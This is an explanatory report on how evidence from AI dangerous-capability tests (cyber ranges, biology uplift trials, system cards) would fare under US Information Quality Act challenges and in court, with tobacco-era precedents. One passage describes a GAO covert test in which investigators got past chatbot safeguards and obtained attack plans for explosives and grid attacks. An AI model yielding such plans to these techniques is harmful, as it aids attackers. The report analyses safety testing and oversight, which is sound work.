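# Can evidence of dangerous AI capabilities survive legal challenge?

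## How AI capability tests become legal evidence

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most evaluations concern cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Developers run them before releasing a model, to decide how much protection it needs, and government institutes in the United States and Britain run their own. Governments have begun to restrict, label and publicly criticise particular models because of the results. The developer of such a model can then challenge whether the evidence meets the legal standards for government science, as tobacco and chemical companies have done for decades with evidence about their products. The outcome depends largely on what the test measured, who ran it and what officials did with the result.

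### A cyber test and a biological test

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that experts build with weaknesses in it. This range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must work through 32 steps to complete the attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The strongest US models reached step 28.5 on average.

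The two institutes concluded from that single success that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They also listed the range's limitations, which anyone disputing the finding would raise first. The network has no defenders or defensive tools, the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers deliberately included a path to the target.

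Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an early cyber test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in the original benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can therefore show the least a model can do but never the most. In a legal dispute, a model's success is hard to challenge, at least for the task tested, but its failure is weak evidence of safety no matter who presents it.

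A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, from the US developer Anthropic, completed a second range that no model had solved before.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 paper on when a test result should trigger action, concludes that no single biological test is equivalent to the cyber range The Last Ones. Evaluators cannot let anyone make a weapon, so they rely on substitute tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to carry out tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025,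 without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

Computer-based tests have produced very different results from the laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with the internet alone. The models often did even better working alone, so the novices were not using them to their full potential. The two studies do not contradict each other, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, but neither establishes how much a current model would help in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the laboratory trial's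 transcripts and notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI had used the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a developer who cited the original trial today as proof that a new model is harmless would be relying on the older models' errors.

### Capability, safeguards and harm

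An official who calls a model dangerous may mean that the model has a harmful capability, that its safeguards fail to contain that capability, or that people could cause more harm with the model than without it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to prevent misuse of a model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block.

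A model's capability and its safeguards need separate proof, as two Anthropic products show. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, in a test setting that left out some of the browser's own defences. Fable 5.1 is on general sale. On most interfaces its filters pass flagged requests to an older, weaker model, so Anthropic puts Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks close to that older model's. An official who restricted Fable 5.1 because of the Firefox score would have shown what the weights can do, but would still need to show that outsiders can get past the filters.

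This separation matters much less for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. When UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment, Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model within days. The institutes reported that Kimi K3's existing safeguards had failed to stop it from attempting attacks. But they tested the US models with safeguards switched off, so their comparison covers capability and not how well the US models' safeguards work.

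*Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a covert test of AI safeguards. Investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks, two involving explosives and two aimed at the electrical grid. The safeguards reacted every time, for instance by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got round them with common techniques and had a feasible plan from each platform in under 12 hours. This is good evidence that the safeguards failed. However, GAO acknowledged that the information was not new. The platforms only made the work faster, taking hours instead of weeks or months.

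Whether speed counts as uplift depends on how the term is defined. Broadly, uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described significant uplift as giving a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else. GAO's plans might not meet that test, but they would count under the broader definition if a comparison with people working without AI confirmed the saving in time. The guidance paper *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping the label "human uplift study" and stating which system was tested, on which people, for which outcome and against what alternative. A lawyer drafting a rule or a complaint should want the same precision. Even if uplift is proven, harm also requires someone with the intent, the materials and the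 luck to avoid being caught.

### Who produces the evidence

Most of the published detail comes from system cards, the long documents that developers release with their models. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives scores, pass marks, scoring rubrics and the model version behind each result. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The model scored 0.58 on a virology exam, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with its help gave it a median rating of 2 on an uplift scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time.

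The conclusions are less definite than the numbers. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. In the card's summary, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 has this capability, but in the body it writes that it is difficult to be fully confident and that it has treated earlier models as CB-1 as a precaution. A regulator could quote the summary as an admission, and the company could cite the body in response. Developers also revise these documents. Sixteen days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed a risk rating in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

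Independent evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, offer a check on developers' own testing. But they usually depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, and their findings often reach the public through the developer's own model card.

CAISI and UK AISI publish much shorter reports. For Kimi K3, they gave the number of attempts, the computing limit, error bars and the known gaps between the range and a real network. They also disclosed that the model's overall cyber score rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They referred readers to earlier reports for the statistical method, and some of their benchmarks are private, so an outsider cannot rerun everything. GAO's public summary identifies the platforms only as A to D, so a developer cannot tell from it which plan came from its own product.

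The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, works largely out of public view. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can designate a "covered frontier model" because its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and customers and academic critics cannot check how close the model was to that threshold. In August 2026, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Evidence of this sort may be sound, but it is much harder to contest.

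### Where a developer can challenge it

The available route depends on what the government, or a private opponent, has done with the test.

| Route | Who decides | What the challenger can win |
|---|---|---|
| Correction request under the Information Quality Act (IQA), the US law on the quality of information that federal agencies publish | The agency that published the information | A correction or withdrawal, but no money |
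| Comments on a proposed rule | The agency writing the rule | A changed or abandoned rule, and objections on record for a later court case |
| Judicial review, a court's examination of whether a government decision was lawful and adequately supported | Federal judges | An order cancelling the decision or sending it back to the agency |
| Objection to expert testimony in a private lawsuit | The trial judge | Exclusion of the testimony, which can sink the other side's case |
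| Constitutional challenge to a law that makes developers disclose information | Judges, usually federal | An order blocking enforcement |
| Proceedings in the European Union | The European Commission at first, then the EU courts | Annulment of a decision, or a smaller fine or none |

A critical report that imposes no duty on anyone is difficult to challenge in court in the United States, because judges generally review only final decisions with legal consequences. A correction request is the more natural way to dispute a publication like the Kimi K3 assessment. A win in court may also have little to do with the science. If judges find that an agency explained its decision badly, they will normally let it try again with the same test results, and a developer can defeat a disclosure law on free-speech grounds without anyone examining a test.

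### Standard of proof

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker may act on it. Lawmakers and courts set it, and it varies with the type of case. In most US civil lawsuits, the claimant must show that a fact is more likely true than not. Judges reviewing an agency's decision usually require less. The agency must have considered the relevant evidence and given rational reasons, but the judges don't have to agree with its decision.

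Statistical significance is a different test from legal proof. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about 6 times in 100, so Hong and colleagues reported no significant difference, but this does not show that the models were useless.

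The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. Their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes people worse) to 2.62. A jury could reasonably find from those figures that the models more likely than not helped novices. It would have much less support for finding that the models doubled a novice's chances of success. A good opposing lawyer would also point out that the researchers devised the pooled analysis after the study, because so few people had finished the tasks.

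Some laws allow officials to act on evidence that scientists would call preliminary, particularly where the possible harm is severe, because officials often can't wait for better evidence. A scientist can leave a question open until someone runs a larger trial, but an official may have to decide whether a model can go on sale next month, and both wrongly allowing the sale and wrongly blocking it have consequences.

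The outcome of a legal challenge also depends on who has the burden of proof. A US agency that restricts a product normally has to justify the restriction. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposes that developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this approach, the system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer could argue that the model cannot do serious harm even if it tries, but this requires the kind of upper limit on capability that Barnett and Thiergart think no test can establish. With the same test scores, a developer could defeat a restriction under the US approach but fail to get its model approved under a safety-case rule.

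## Petitions under the US Information Quality Act

The main weakness of a correction request under the Information Quality Act is that the agency that published the disputed report also decides whether to correct it.

### Two sentences in a spending law

Congress passed the IQA in December 2000 as section 515 of an act that funded the Treasury and other parts of government. The section has two sentences. The first required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, to issue guidelines on the quality of the information that federal agencies publish. The second required those guidelines to make each agency write its own version, set up a way for "affected persons" to obtain corrections, and report to OMB the complaints it received.

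Jim Tozzi, a former senior OMB official who had reviewed regulations, wrote much of the text. By 2000 he was a lobbyist and ran the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, an industry-backed group. Philip Morris, one of his clients, took a close interest in the idea. Representative Jo Ann Emerson of Missouri put the provision into the spending bill. GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2006) notes that Congress held no hearings or debates on it and produced no committee report. This mattered later because the provision's two sentences do not mention lawsuits, and judges had no record of what Congress intended.

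### What the guidelines require

OMB issued its final guidelines in February 2002. They use "quality" as an umbrella term for three things:

- **Utility** is how useful the information is to the people who are meant to use it, for the purpose they are meant to use it for.
- **Integrity** is security, so that nobody can alter or corrupt the information without authority.
- **Objectivity** covers both presentation and substance. The agency must present the information accurately, clearly, completely and without bias, and the information itself must be accurate, reliable and unbiased.

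Disputes about scientific findings are mostly about objectivity. An agency could report an accurate test score and still fail the presentation part of that standard if it left out the test conditions.

The guidelines set a stricter standard for influential information, which an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. Under OMB memorandum M-19-15, *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019), evidence used in a policy decision is influential if it is a principal basis for the decision, meaning that officials would find it difficult to reach the same decision without it. The importance of the decision alone does not make the evidence influential. If an agency restricted a model based on four separate tests, it could argue that no single test was influential.

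Influential analysis must be "capable of being substantially reproduced". Under the 2002 guidelines, this means that an independent analyst who applied identical methods to the original or supporting data would get similar results, within an acceptable margin of imprecision or error. This margin is smaller for more important information. The requirement is a test of the analysis and does not normally require repeating the experiment. Agencies consult scientists in the field and then decide which kinds of original data the standard should cover.

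Under M-19-15, agencies should publish any specialised code they used, where law and policy allow. If a result comes from a statistical model or machine learning, they must at least disclose the methods, design parameters, equations or algorithms, and assumptions. But they do not have to disclose trade secrets, private data or other confidential material. OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), a set of answers to agencies' common questions, says that an agency withholding such material must carry out and document especially rigorous checks on the robustness of its results, and disclose its data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions. A requester who cannot get the data can therefore still ask to see the checks.

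If independent outside experts have formally reviewed the data and analysis, the guidelines presume that the information is objective, and a requester needs a persuasive argument to overcome that presumption. Since 2005, OMB has also required agencies to obtain peer review of influential scientific information before they publish it. OMB considered requiring that influential results be confirmed, but rejected this as too stringent. Executive Order 14303, which President Trump signed in 2025, places further demands on government science.

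The guidelines cover only information that an agency disseminates, meaning that it starts or sponsors the distribution to the public. They exclude material that stays inside government, replies to freedom-of-information requests, press releases, archival records and adjudicative processes, in which an agency decides a particular party's case. A secret test result that one agency passes to another is therefore outside the IQA. Outside research is covered when an agency relies on it in a way that makes it look like the agency's own view. An agency that based a policy on a developer's system card would be responsible for the quality of the figures in it.

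### From filing to appeal

To request a correction, a person identifies the information, explains how it breaches the guidelines and proposes a correction. Companies and trade associations can count as "affected persons", and each agency decides exactly who qualifies. According to OMB, a request can target errors of fact, attribution or data, misused statistical or laboratory techniques, and statements about the state of knowledge that do not meet the guidelines. A request cannot be used to reopen the policy, so a developer could ask an agency to correct the error bars on a cyber test, but not to reconsider whether the government should buy the model.

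If the agency is taking public comments on a proposed rule or draft report, it will often treat the request as another comment. If the requester already made the same argument in an earlier comment round, the agency can reply with a short letter pointing to its earlier answer.

M-19-15 gives agencies up to 120 days to respond to a petition, unless the petitioner agrees to wait longer. Vought complained that agencies often extended their own deadlines and took a year or more. The response must address each argument about data quality and should stay out of the policy debate. Agencies must show OMB the draft before sending it, so that OMB can check that it meets these requirements.

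OMB's review puts a White House office between the agency's scientists and the requester. It could force an evasive agency to give a proper answer, but it could also let an administration favour a requester it likes. OMB was helping agencies with their responses well before 2019. GAO examined nine requests to four agencies and found no sign that OMB had substantially changed the answers, although that was under an earlier, looser arrangement.

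An agency that accepts a complaint chooses how much to correct. It is often enough to issue an errata sheet that lists the errors and explains how they affect the conclusions. If the agency has to redo its analysis, the new version must meet the same quality standards as the original. A significant change to influential, peer-reviewed information should go through peer review again.

New evidence is less likely to produce a quick correction. OMB tells agencies that they may wait until the next scheduled revision to consider a new study, and that one new study may not justify updating a review of a whole field. AI models change within months, so a developer that relied on tests newer than the government's could win the scientific argument while the old report stayed online.

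**Appeal.** A requester who loses can ask the agency to reconsider. The people who decide the appeal must not have worked on the first response and should be senior enough to overrule colleagues. Some agencies use a panel of senior managers. The experts who produced the disputed information may still give their views to the panel. OMB sees the draft appeal decision, as it does the draft of the first response. M-19-15 sets no deadline for the appeal and no penalty for missing the 120-day limit on the first response.

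### What requests have achieved

In the first year, agencies reported more than 24,600 correction requests, nearly all of them to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) about flood insurance maps. The next year FEMA stopped counting these under the IQA, and the government-wide total fell to 62. GAO therefore concentrated on 80 substantive requests from fiscal years 2003 and 2004, which concerned scientific, environmental or other complex information. GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2015) counted requests again for fiscal years 2010 to 2014 and found 87 of all kinds on agencies' websites.

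| | Fiscal 2003–04 | Fiscal 2010–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests studied | 80, substantive only | 87, of which 66 disputed data or its interpretation |
| Full or partial correction | 22 | 26 |
| No correction | 48 | 59 |
| Still open when GAO counted | 10 | 2 |
| Appeals | 39 | 19 |
| Appeals that won a change | 8 (7 in another GAO table) | 0 |

In both periods, between a quarter and a third of requests led to some change, but this overstates requesters' success in challenging the science. Of the 26 corrections in the later period, 15 were partial. In those cases, the agency typically clarified a sentence or added a title to an appendix and left the underlying data unchanged. The later requests also included 18 on administrative matters. One reported that a patent database showed the wrong images, and the Patent and Trademark Office fixed them in two weeks.

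Businesses, trade groups and other profit-making interests filed 44 of the 80 substantive requests in the first period. Non-profit and advocacy groups filed 22, private citizens 10 and government bodies 4. It is unclear from the later figures whether industry's share rose or fell, because GAO put trade associations and advocacy organisations in a single category, which accounted for 50 of the 87 requests. Businesses filing under their own names filed another 13. In the first period, industry filed 25 of the 39 appeals and won changes in 4. Private citizens succeeded in 3 of 7, but there were too few appeals to prove much.

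Agencies were slow to resolve substantive requests. In March 2004, a group of property associations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to correct a statement about water billing in apartment buildings. The EPA's target was 90 days for each stage, but it took 146 days to respond and another 323 to reject the appeal, partly because it was waiting for a study to finish. A challenge to the rule that made airline pilots stop flying at 60 was still open more than three and a half years after a private citizen filed it.

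All these cases predate M-19-15, so they cannot show whether the 120-day limit works. OMB has since collected figures for fiscal years 2019 to 2023 and told GAO that it was building a website to show requests and appeals at each agency over time. It will need to reconcile the numbers first, because for 2010 to 2014 eight agencies reported one total to OMB and posted a different one on their own websites.

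### Delay or accountability

Critics of the IQA, such as the watchdog group OMB Watch, saw it as a way for industry to slow regulation and suppress findings it disliked. Every request makes government scientists defend their work again, and a company can pay for many more requests than an agency's scientists can answer. An early example was a petition over the weedkiller atrazine. The worry is greatest before an agency formally proposes a rule. GAO accepted that a request at that stage could affect when or whether an agency starts to write a rule.

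Some evidence supports this view. A single appeal by the US Chamber of Commerce covered 16 EPA databases, potentially affecting health assessments and pollution clean-up decisions. Several agencies put the cost of handling requests at "many thousands of dollars", because biologists, toxicologists and senior managers had to review them, and Congress provided no extra money. But officials told GAO that the work had not been overly burdensome, though they had no data to support this. Only 16 of the first 80 substantive requests concerned rules, and agencies handled 10 of those as ordinary public comments. Later, the whole government received about 17 requests a year, which is not enough to paralyse it, although a few well-aimed requests could still hold up a small office.

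Supporters see the IQA as basic accountability. They argue that agency decisions cost companies and households billions of dollars, so the people affected should be able to check the evidence and get mistakes fixed. *House Passes McClain Bill to Stop Bad Data from Wrecking American Jobs*, from the office of Rep. Lisa McClain, accuses agencies of gambling with jobs and family budgets.

The Florida panther case is a better example for the defenders. In May 2004 an organisation of public employees who work on the environment, together with one federal employee, challenged documents that the Fish and Wildlife Service used to protect the panther. They pointed to errors in peer-reviewed research on its habitat and in estimates of its population. In March 2005, after an appeal, the agency suspended its draft conservation strategy and corrected other key documents. The requesters wanted better protection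 for the panther, and the errors were real. The case also shows that a requester can overcome the presumption in favour of peer-reviewed work.

The figures show that a requester should not expect an agency to abandon a major finding. They do not show how often agencies softened reports in advance to avoid complaints, as critics fear, or checked them more carefully for the same reason, as supporters hope, so the argument between the two sides can't be settled from these figures.

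### Salt Institute v. Leavitt

A requester who loses an appeal may then try to sue, as the Salt Institute, the trade association for salt producers, did in a dispute over a diet trial called DASH-Sodium. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal research agency, funded the trial. Researchers assigned 412 adults either to a typical American diet or to one rich in fruit, vegetables and low-fat dairy products. Each person ate high, medium and low amounts of salt, for a month at a time. On both diets, blood pressure fell as salt intake fell, and the agency used the results to support its advice that Americans in general should eat less salt.

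In 2003 the Salt Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce filed a correction request. They argued that the published averages might hide large differences between groups, and that some people might gain little from eating less salt. To check this, they asked for the trial's unpublished figures for each subgroup at each level of salt. Their legal argument was that the agency's advice was influential, so outsiders had to be able to reproduce the analysis behind it. The agency refused and then rejected their appeal.

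The two groups sued the Department of Health and Human Services, and a federal judge in Virginia dismissed the case in 2004. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2006 because the groups had no standing. To have standing in a federal court, a claimant must show a real injury that the defendant caused and that a court can put right. The groups said they were injured because the government had withheld data and published incorrect advice. Being denied information can count as an injury, but only if a law gives the claimant a right to that information. The court held that the IQA "creates no legal rights in any third parties". The act requires OMB to write guidelines but does not entitle anyone to data or to a correction.

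The judges did not consider whether the salt advice was sound or whether the agency had followed the guidelines. A developer with a strong scientific case would face the same obstacle. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Maryland, where NIST, CAISI's parent body, has its headquarters.

A developer could try to show a different injury, such as contracts it lost because of a government report. That might give it standing, but it would still need a law that lets it sue. The trial judge in the salt case had also ruled that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, did not allow the suit. The judge reasoned that refusing a correction request was not a final action with legal consequences, and that the guidelines left too much to the agency's discretion for a court to apply them. The appeals court did not need to rule on this.

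### Later rulings

Other courts have mostly followed the Fourth Circuit. In *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. EPA* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an IQA argument about air pollution data and said that almost every court had read the law as giving outsiders no rights. A former head of the OMB office that runs the programme told GAO that the IQA lost most of its momentum after courts held that they could not review it, and that few outsiders file requests as a result.

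Two appeals courts decided cases on narrower grounds. In *Prime Time International v. Vilsack* (2010), a cigar company disputed fees charged by the Department of Agriculture. The court in Washington ruled against the company because OMB's guidelines exclude adjudicative processes. In *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015), a former drug company executive wanted the department to correct a press release about his fraud conviction. He lost in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, because the guidelines exclude press releases. Neither court needed to rule that nobody can ever sue over an IQA response, and Tozzi's group has argued since *Prime Time* that the question remains open.

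Both decisions also deferred to the government's reading of the law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting any reasonable agency interpretation. A requester could now ask a court to reconsider the exclusions. The argument would be difficult because Congress expressly told OMB to write the guidelines, and *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate such choices. Even a win would only bring more documents within the guidelines, and would not create a right to sue.

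A developer has a more realistic chance when an agency uses the disputed information to support a binding decision. The developer can then challenge that decision under the Administrative Procedure Act without relying on the IQA. An earlier correction request would still help, because it would show that the agency knew about the alleged error, and the agency would have to defend its answer. A developer may therefore want to file a careful request even if it expects the agency to deny it.

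### The 2026 bill

Congress is considering changes to the law. The House's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (H.R. 6329) would give OMB a year to update its guidelines and agencies another year to update theirs. Agencies would have to rely on the best reasonably available information that is fit for purpose when they write rules and guidance. They would also have to publish the "critical factual material" behind each rule or guidance document and, when they invite public comment, let people comment on that material. Courts have long expected much of this for rules, so the bigger change would be for guidance.

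Agencies could still withhold anything that a statute bars them from disclosing, but they would have to explain why and describe any steps to widen access. The bill would also let people seek corrections to influential information that one agency published and another used in a rule or guidance. For example, if a regulator based a rule on a CAISI assessment, a developer could raise errors in the assessment directly with the regulator. A report that no agency used in this way would stay under the existing system.

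The bill creates no right to sue and provides no new money. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2026), Representative William Timmons, a Republican, said it would keep many disputes out of court. It could also send more disputes to court, because a company challenging a rule would have more of the agency's evidence to attack. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, supported the bill as a way to make agencies' models, methods and sources public. A similar bill passed the House by 377 votes to 4 in the previous Congress but did not become law.

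The House passed H.R. 6329 on 24 February 2026 by 362 votes to 1, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series I* (2026). The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. In June 2026, Congress Docket's page on the bill, *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, still listed that as the last action.

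## The tobacco industry and the secondhand smoke assessment

Philip Morris's interest in what became the IQA grew partly out of a dispute with the EPA over secondhand smoke. In January 1993 the agency published an assessment, dated December 1992, which concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, killing about 3,000 American nonsmokers a year. Tobacco companies fought the assessment in court for nine years. Some of their statistical criticisms were sound, but they were also running a campaign with the stated aim of discrediting it.

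### How the EPA pooled the studies

In *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992), the EPA began with what scientists already knew about smoking. Smokers have far more lung cancer than nonsmokers, and secondhand smoke contains the same carcinogens in diluted form. Blood and urine tests confirm that nonsmokers absorb it. The agency judged that this evidence alone justified putting secondhand smoke in Group A, its category for substances known to cause cancer in people. It then looked for higher rates of lung cancer in people exposed at everyday levels.

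The assessment used 30 studies from eight countries, all of women who had never smoked. Each compared women married to smokers with women married to nonsmokers and estimated a relative risk, which is roughly the rate of lung cancer in the first group divided by the rate in the second. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, and 1.19 means the rate is 19% higher in the first group.

The comparison has errors in both directions. Women with nonsmoking husbands still breathed smoke at work and in public, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. But some women who said they had never smoked had, and because smokers tend to marry smokers, this makes the difference look larger. The EPA reduced each study's result to correct for the misreporting, from 1.29 to 1.28 in the largest US study and by more in some others (from 2.07 to 1.89 in one).

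Next, the agency combined the studies within each country. It averaged the logarithms of the relative risks and weighted each study by the inverse of its variance:

ln(RR pooled) = Σ wᵢ ln(RRᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / variance of ln(RRᵢ)

Precise studies, which are usually the large ones, therefore count for more. Two of the 11 US studies carried 60% of the weight.

| Place | Studies | Pooled relative risk | 90% confidence interval |
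|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 2 | 2.01 | 1.42–2.84 |
| Hong Kong | 4 | 1.48 | 1.21–1.81 |
| Japan | 5 | 1.41 | 1.18–1.69 |
| United States | 11 | 1.19 | 1.04–1.35 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 1.17 | 0.84–1.62 |
| China | 4 | 0.95 | 0.81–1.12 |

Two of the Chinese studies came from areas where smoke from indoor heating and cooking could have hidden any effect of tobacco. The EPA also ranked all 30 studies in four tiers by how useful they were likely to be. When it kept only the top two tiers, the US estimate rose slightly to 1.22.

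The stronger evidence came from comparing levels of exposure. All 17 studies that recorded how much the husband smoked found a higher risk among the most exposed women. Fourteen studies allowed a test for a trend, and in ten of them risk rose significantly with exposure. To produce that pattern, another factor, such as diet, would have to vary with how much the husband smoked.

The estimate of 3,000 deaths required more assumptions. The EPA adjusted the US relative risk for smoke from sources other than a spouse and extended the results to men and former smokers. Varying the two most uncertain inputs produced estimates from 400 to 7,000 deaths, though the agency considered both extremes unlikely.

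### The 90% interval

A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval for a relative risk excludes 1, researchers call the result statistically significant. Most researchers use a 95% interval, which is wider than a 90% interval and so more likely to include 1.

The EPA chose 90% confidence intervals to match its one-tailed tests. A two-tailed test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding harm and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding protection. A one-tailed test allows the full 5% for harm, which makes harm easier to find. The EPA reasoned that nobody seriously expected secondhand smoke to protect people from cancer.

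According to Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests* (2012), a lawyer's critique of the assessment, the agency used 95% intervals in its 1990 draft and switched later. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist who advised the panel reviewing the report, objected in 1992 that the late change looked like an attempt to influence the outcome. His criticism was sound, because an analyst who picks the threshold after seeing the data is more likely to report a false positive, even if either threshold would have been defensible at the start.

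EPA's *Setting the Record Straight* (1994) replied that the agency had used one-tailed tests for lung cancer in both public drafts, and 90% intervals in earlier assessments of radon and dioxin. The critics' account and the agency's can both be true if the first draft paired one-tailed tests with 95% intervals. The agency could have avoided the suspicion by announcing its method before it analysed the studies.

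Switching from a 95% to a 90% confidence interval made less difference than critics claimed. Based on the published figures, a 95% interval for the pooled US result would run from about 1.02 to 1.39, which still excludes 1. The switch did matter for the largest US study taken alone, because its 90% interval started at 1.03 and a 95% interval would have started just below 1.

### Other criticisms

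Critics also attacked the EPA for mostly leaving out research on smoke at work and in childhood. The EPA explained that there were fewer such studies, with fewer cases, and that it wanted a uniform set. That is reasonable, but it would have been better to analyze the omitted research separately, since the EPA attributed most of the 3,000 deaths it estimated to smoke from sources other than a spouse.

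A modest bias could also create or hide a relative risk as small as 1.19. The EPA checked six possible alternative explanations, including diet and occupation, and concluded that none was likely to account for the result. In response to the industry's claim that fatty diets were to blame, it pointed out that the link was strong in Japan, where people ate little fat. These replies weakened the objection but did not rule out bias as an explanation for the US figure.

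The industry had a weaker case on a 1992 study of women in Missouri, which appeared after the EPA's cut-off date and found no overall increase in risk. Critics said that including it would have overturned the EPA's conclusion, but adding only that study would have been as selective as what they accused the EPA of doing. The Missouri study also found a higher risk among the most exposed women, and another new study, in Florida, found a 60% increase overall.

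Counting studies without statistically significant results was an older tactic. Katzenstein Associates (1987), a consultancy, pointed out in a booklet that none of six American studies showed a statistically significant increase, and called the concern "overstated and unsupported". However, small studies often miss real effects. The EPA calculated that seven of its 11 US studies had only about a 20% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5. A nonsignificant result from any one of them was therefore weak evidence against an effect, which is why the EPA pooled the studies.

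The tobacco industry's "cigarette equivalents" had no scientific merit. Its advertisements took the amount of one smoke component in a nonsmoker's air and expressed it as a very small number of cigarettes. Secondhand smoke and the smoke that smokers inhale contain compounds in very different proportions, so the number depends on which compound the advertiser picks. The EPA's reviewers rejected the method, and R.J. Reynolds conceded in one of its advertisements that it might not be relevant to risk.

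The two sides also disagreed about how much the EPA's classification of secondhand smoke depended on the pooled estimate. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accused the EPA of breaking its own guidelines and assuming that secondhand smoke behaves like the smoke that smokers inhale. In a reply also published by Cato, defenders of the assessment said that the agency had pooled the studies to estimate the number of deaths and had based the classification on all the evidence. That is broadly right, although the EPA also cited the pooled results to support the classification.

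### Nine years in court

In June 1993 a growers' cooperative, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and others sued the EPA over the secondhand smoke assessment in federal court in North Carolina. The agency had written the assessment under a 1986 law on radon and indoor air, which let it do research and publish findings but not regulate. The law also required an advisory group with members from industry, the states, science and public-interest organisations, but the EPA had relied on its existing Science Advisory Board instead.

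The EPA asked Judge William Osteen to dismiss the case because the report was not binding. He refused in 1994, reasoning that it had immediate practical effects, and in 1995 he ruled that the companies had standing because it had damaged their sales and reputations. In July 1998 he ruled for them on most of the merits. ELR's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998), a digest of the ruling, says he held that the EPA had broken the law by failing to set up the advisory group, and found evidence that it had "cherry picked" its data. He also found that it had changed its method to reach a significant result. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact* quotes his statement that the EPA "publicly committed to a conclusion before research had begun". Osteen cancelled the chapters on lung cancer and left those on children's illnesses in place.

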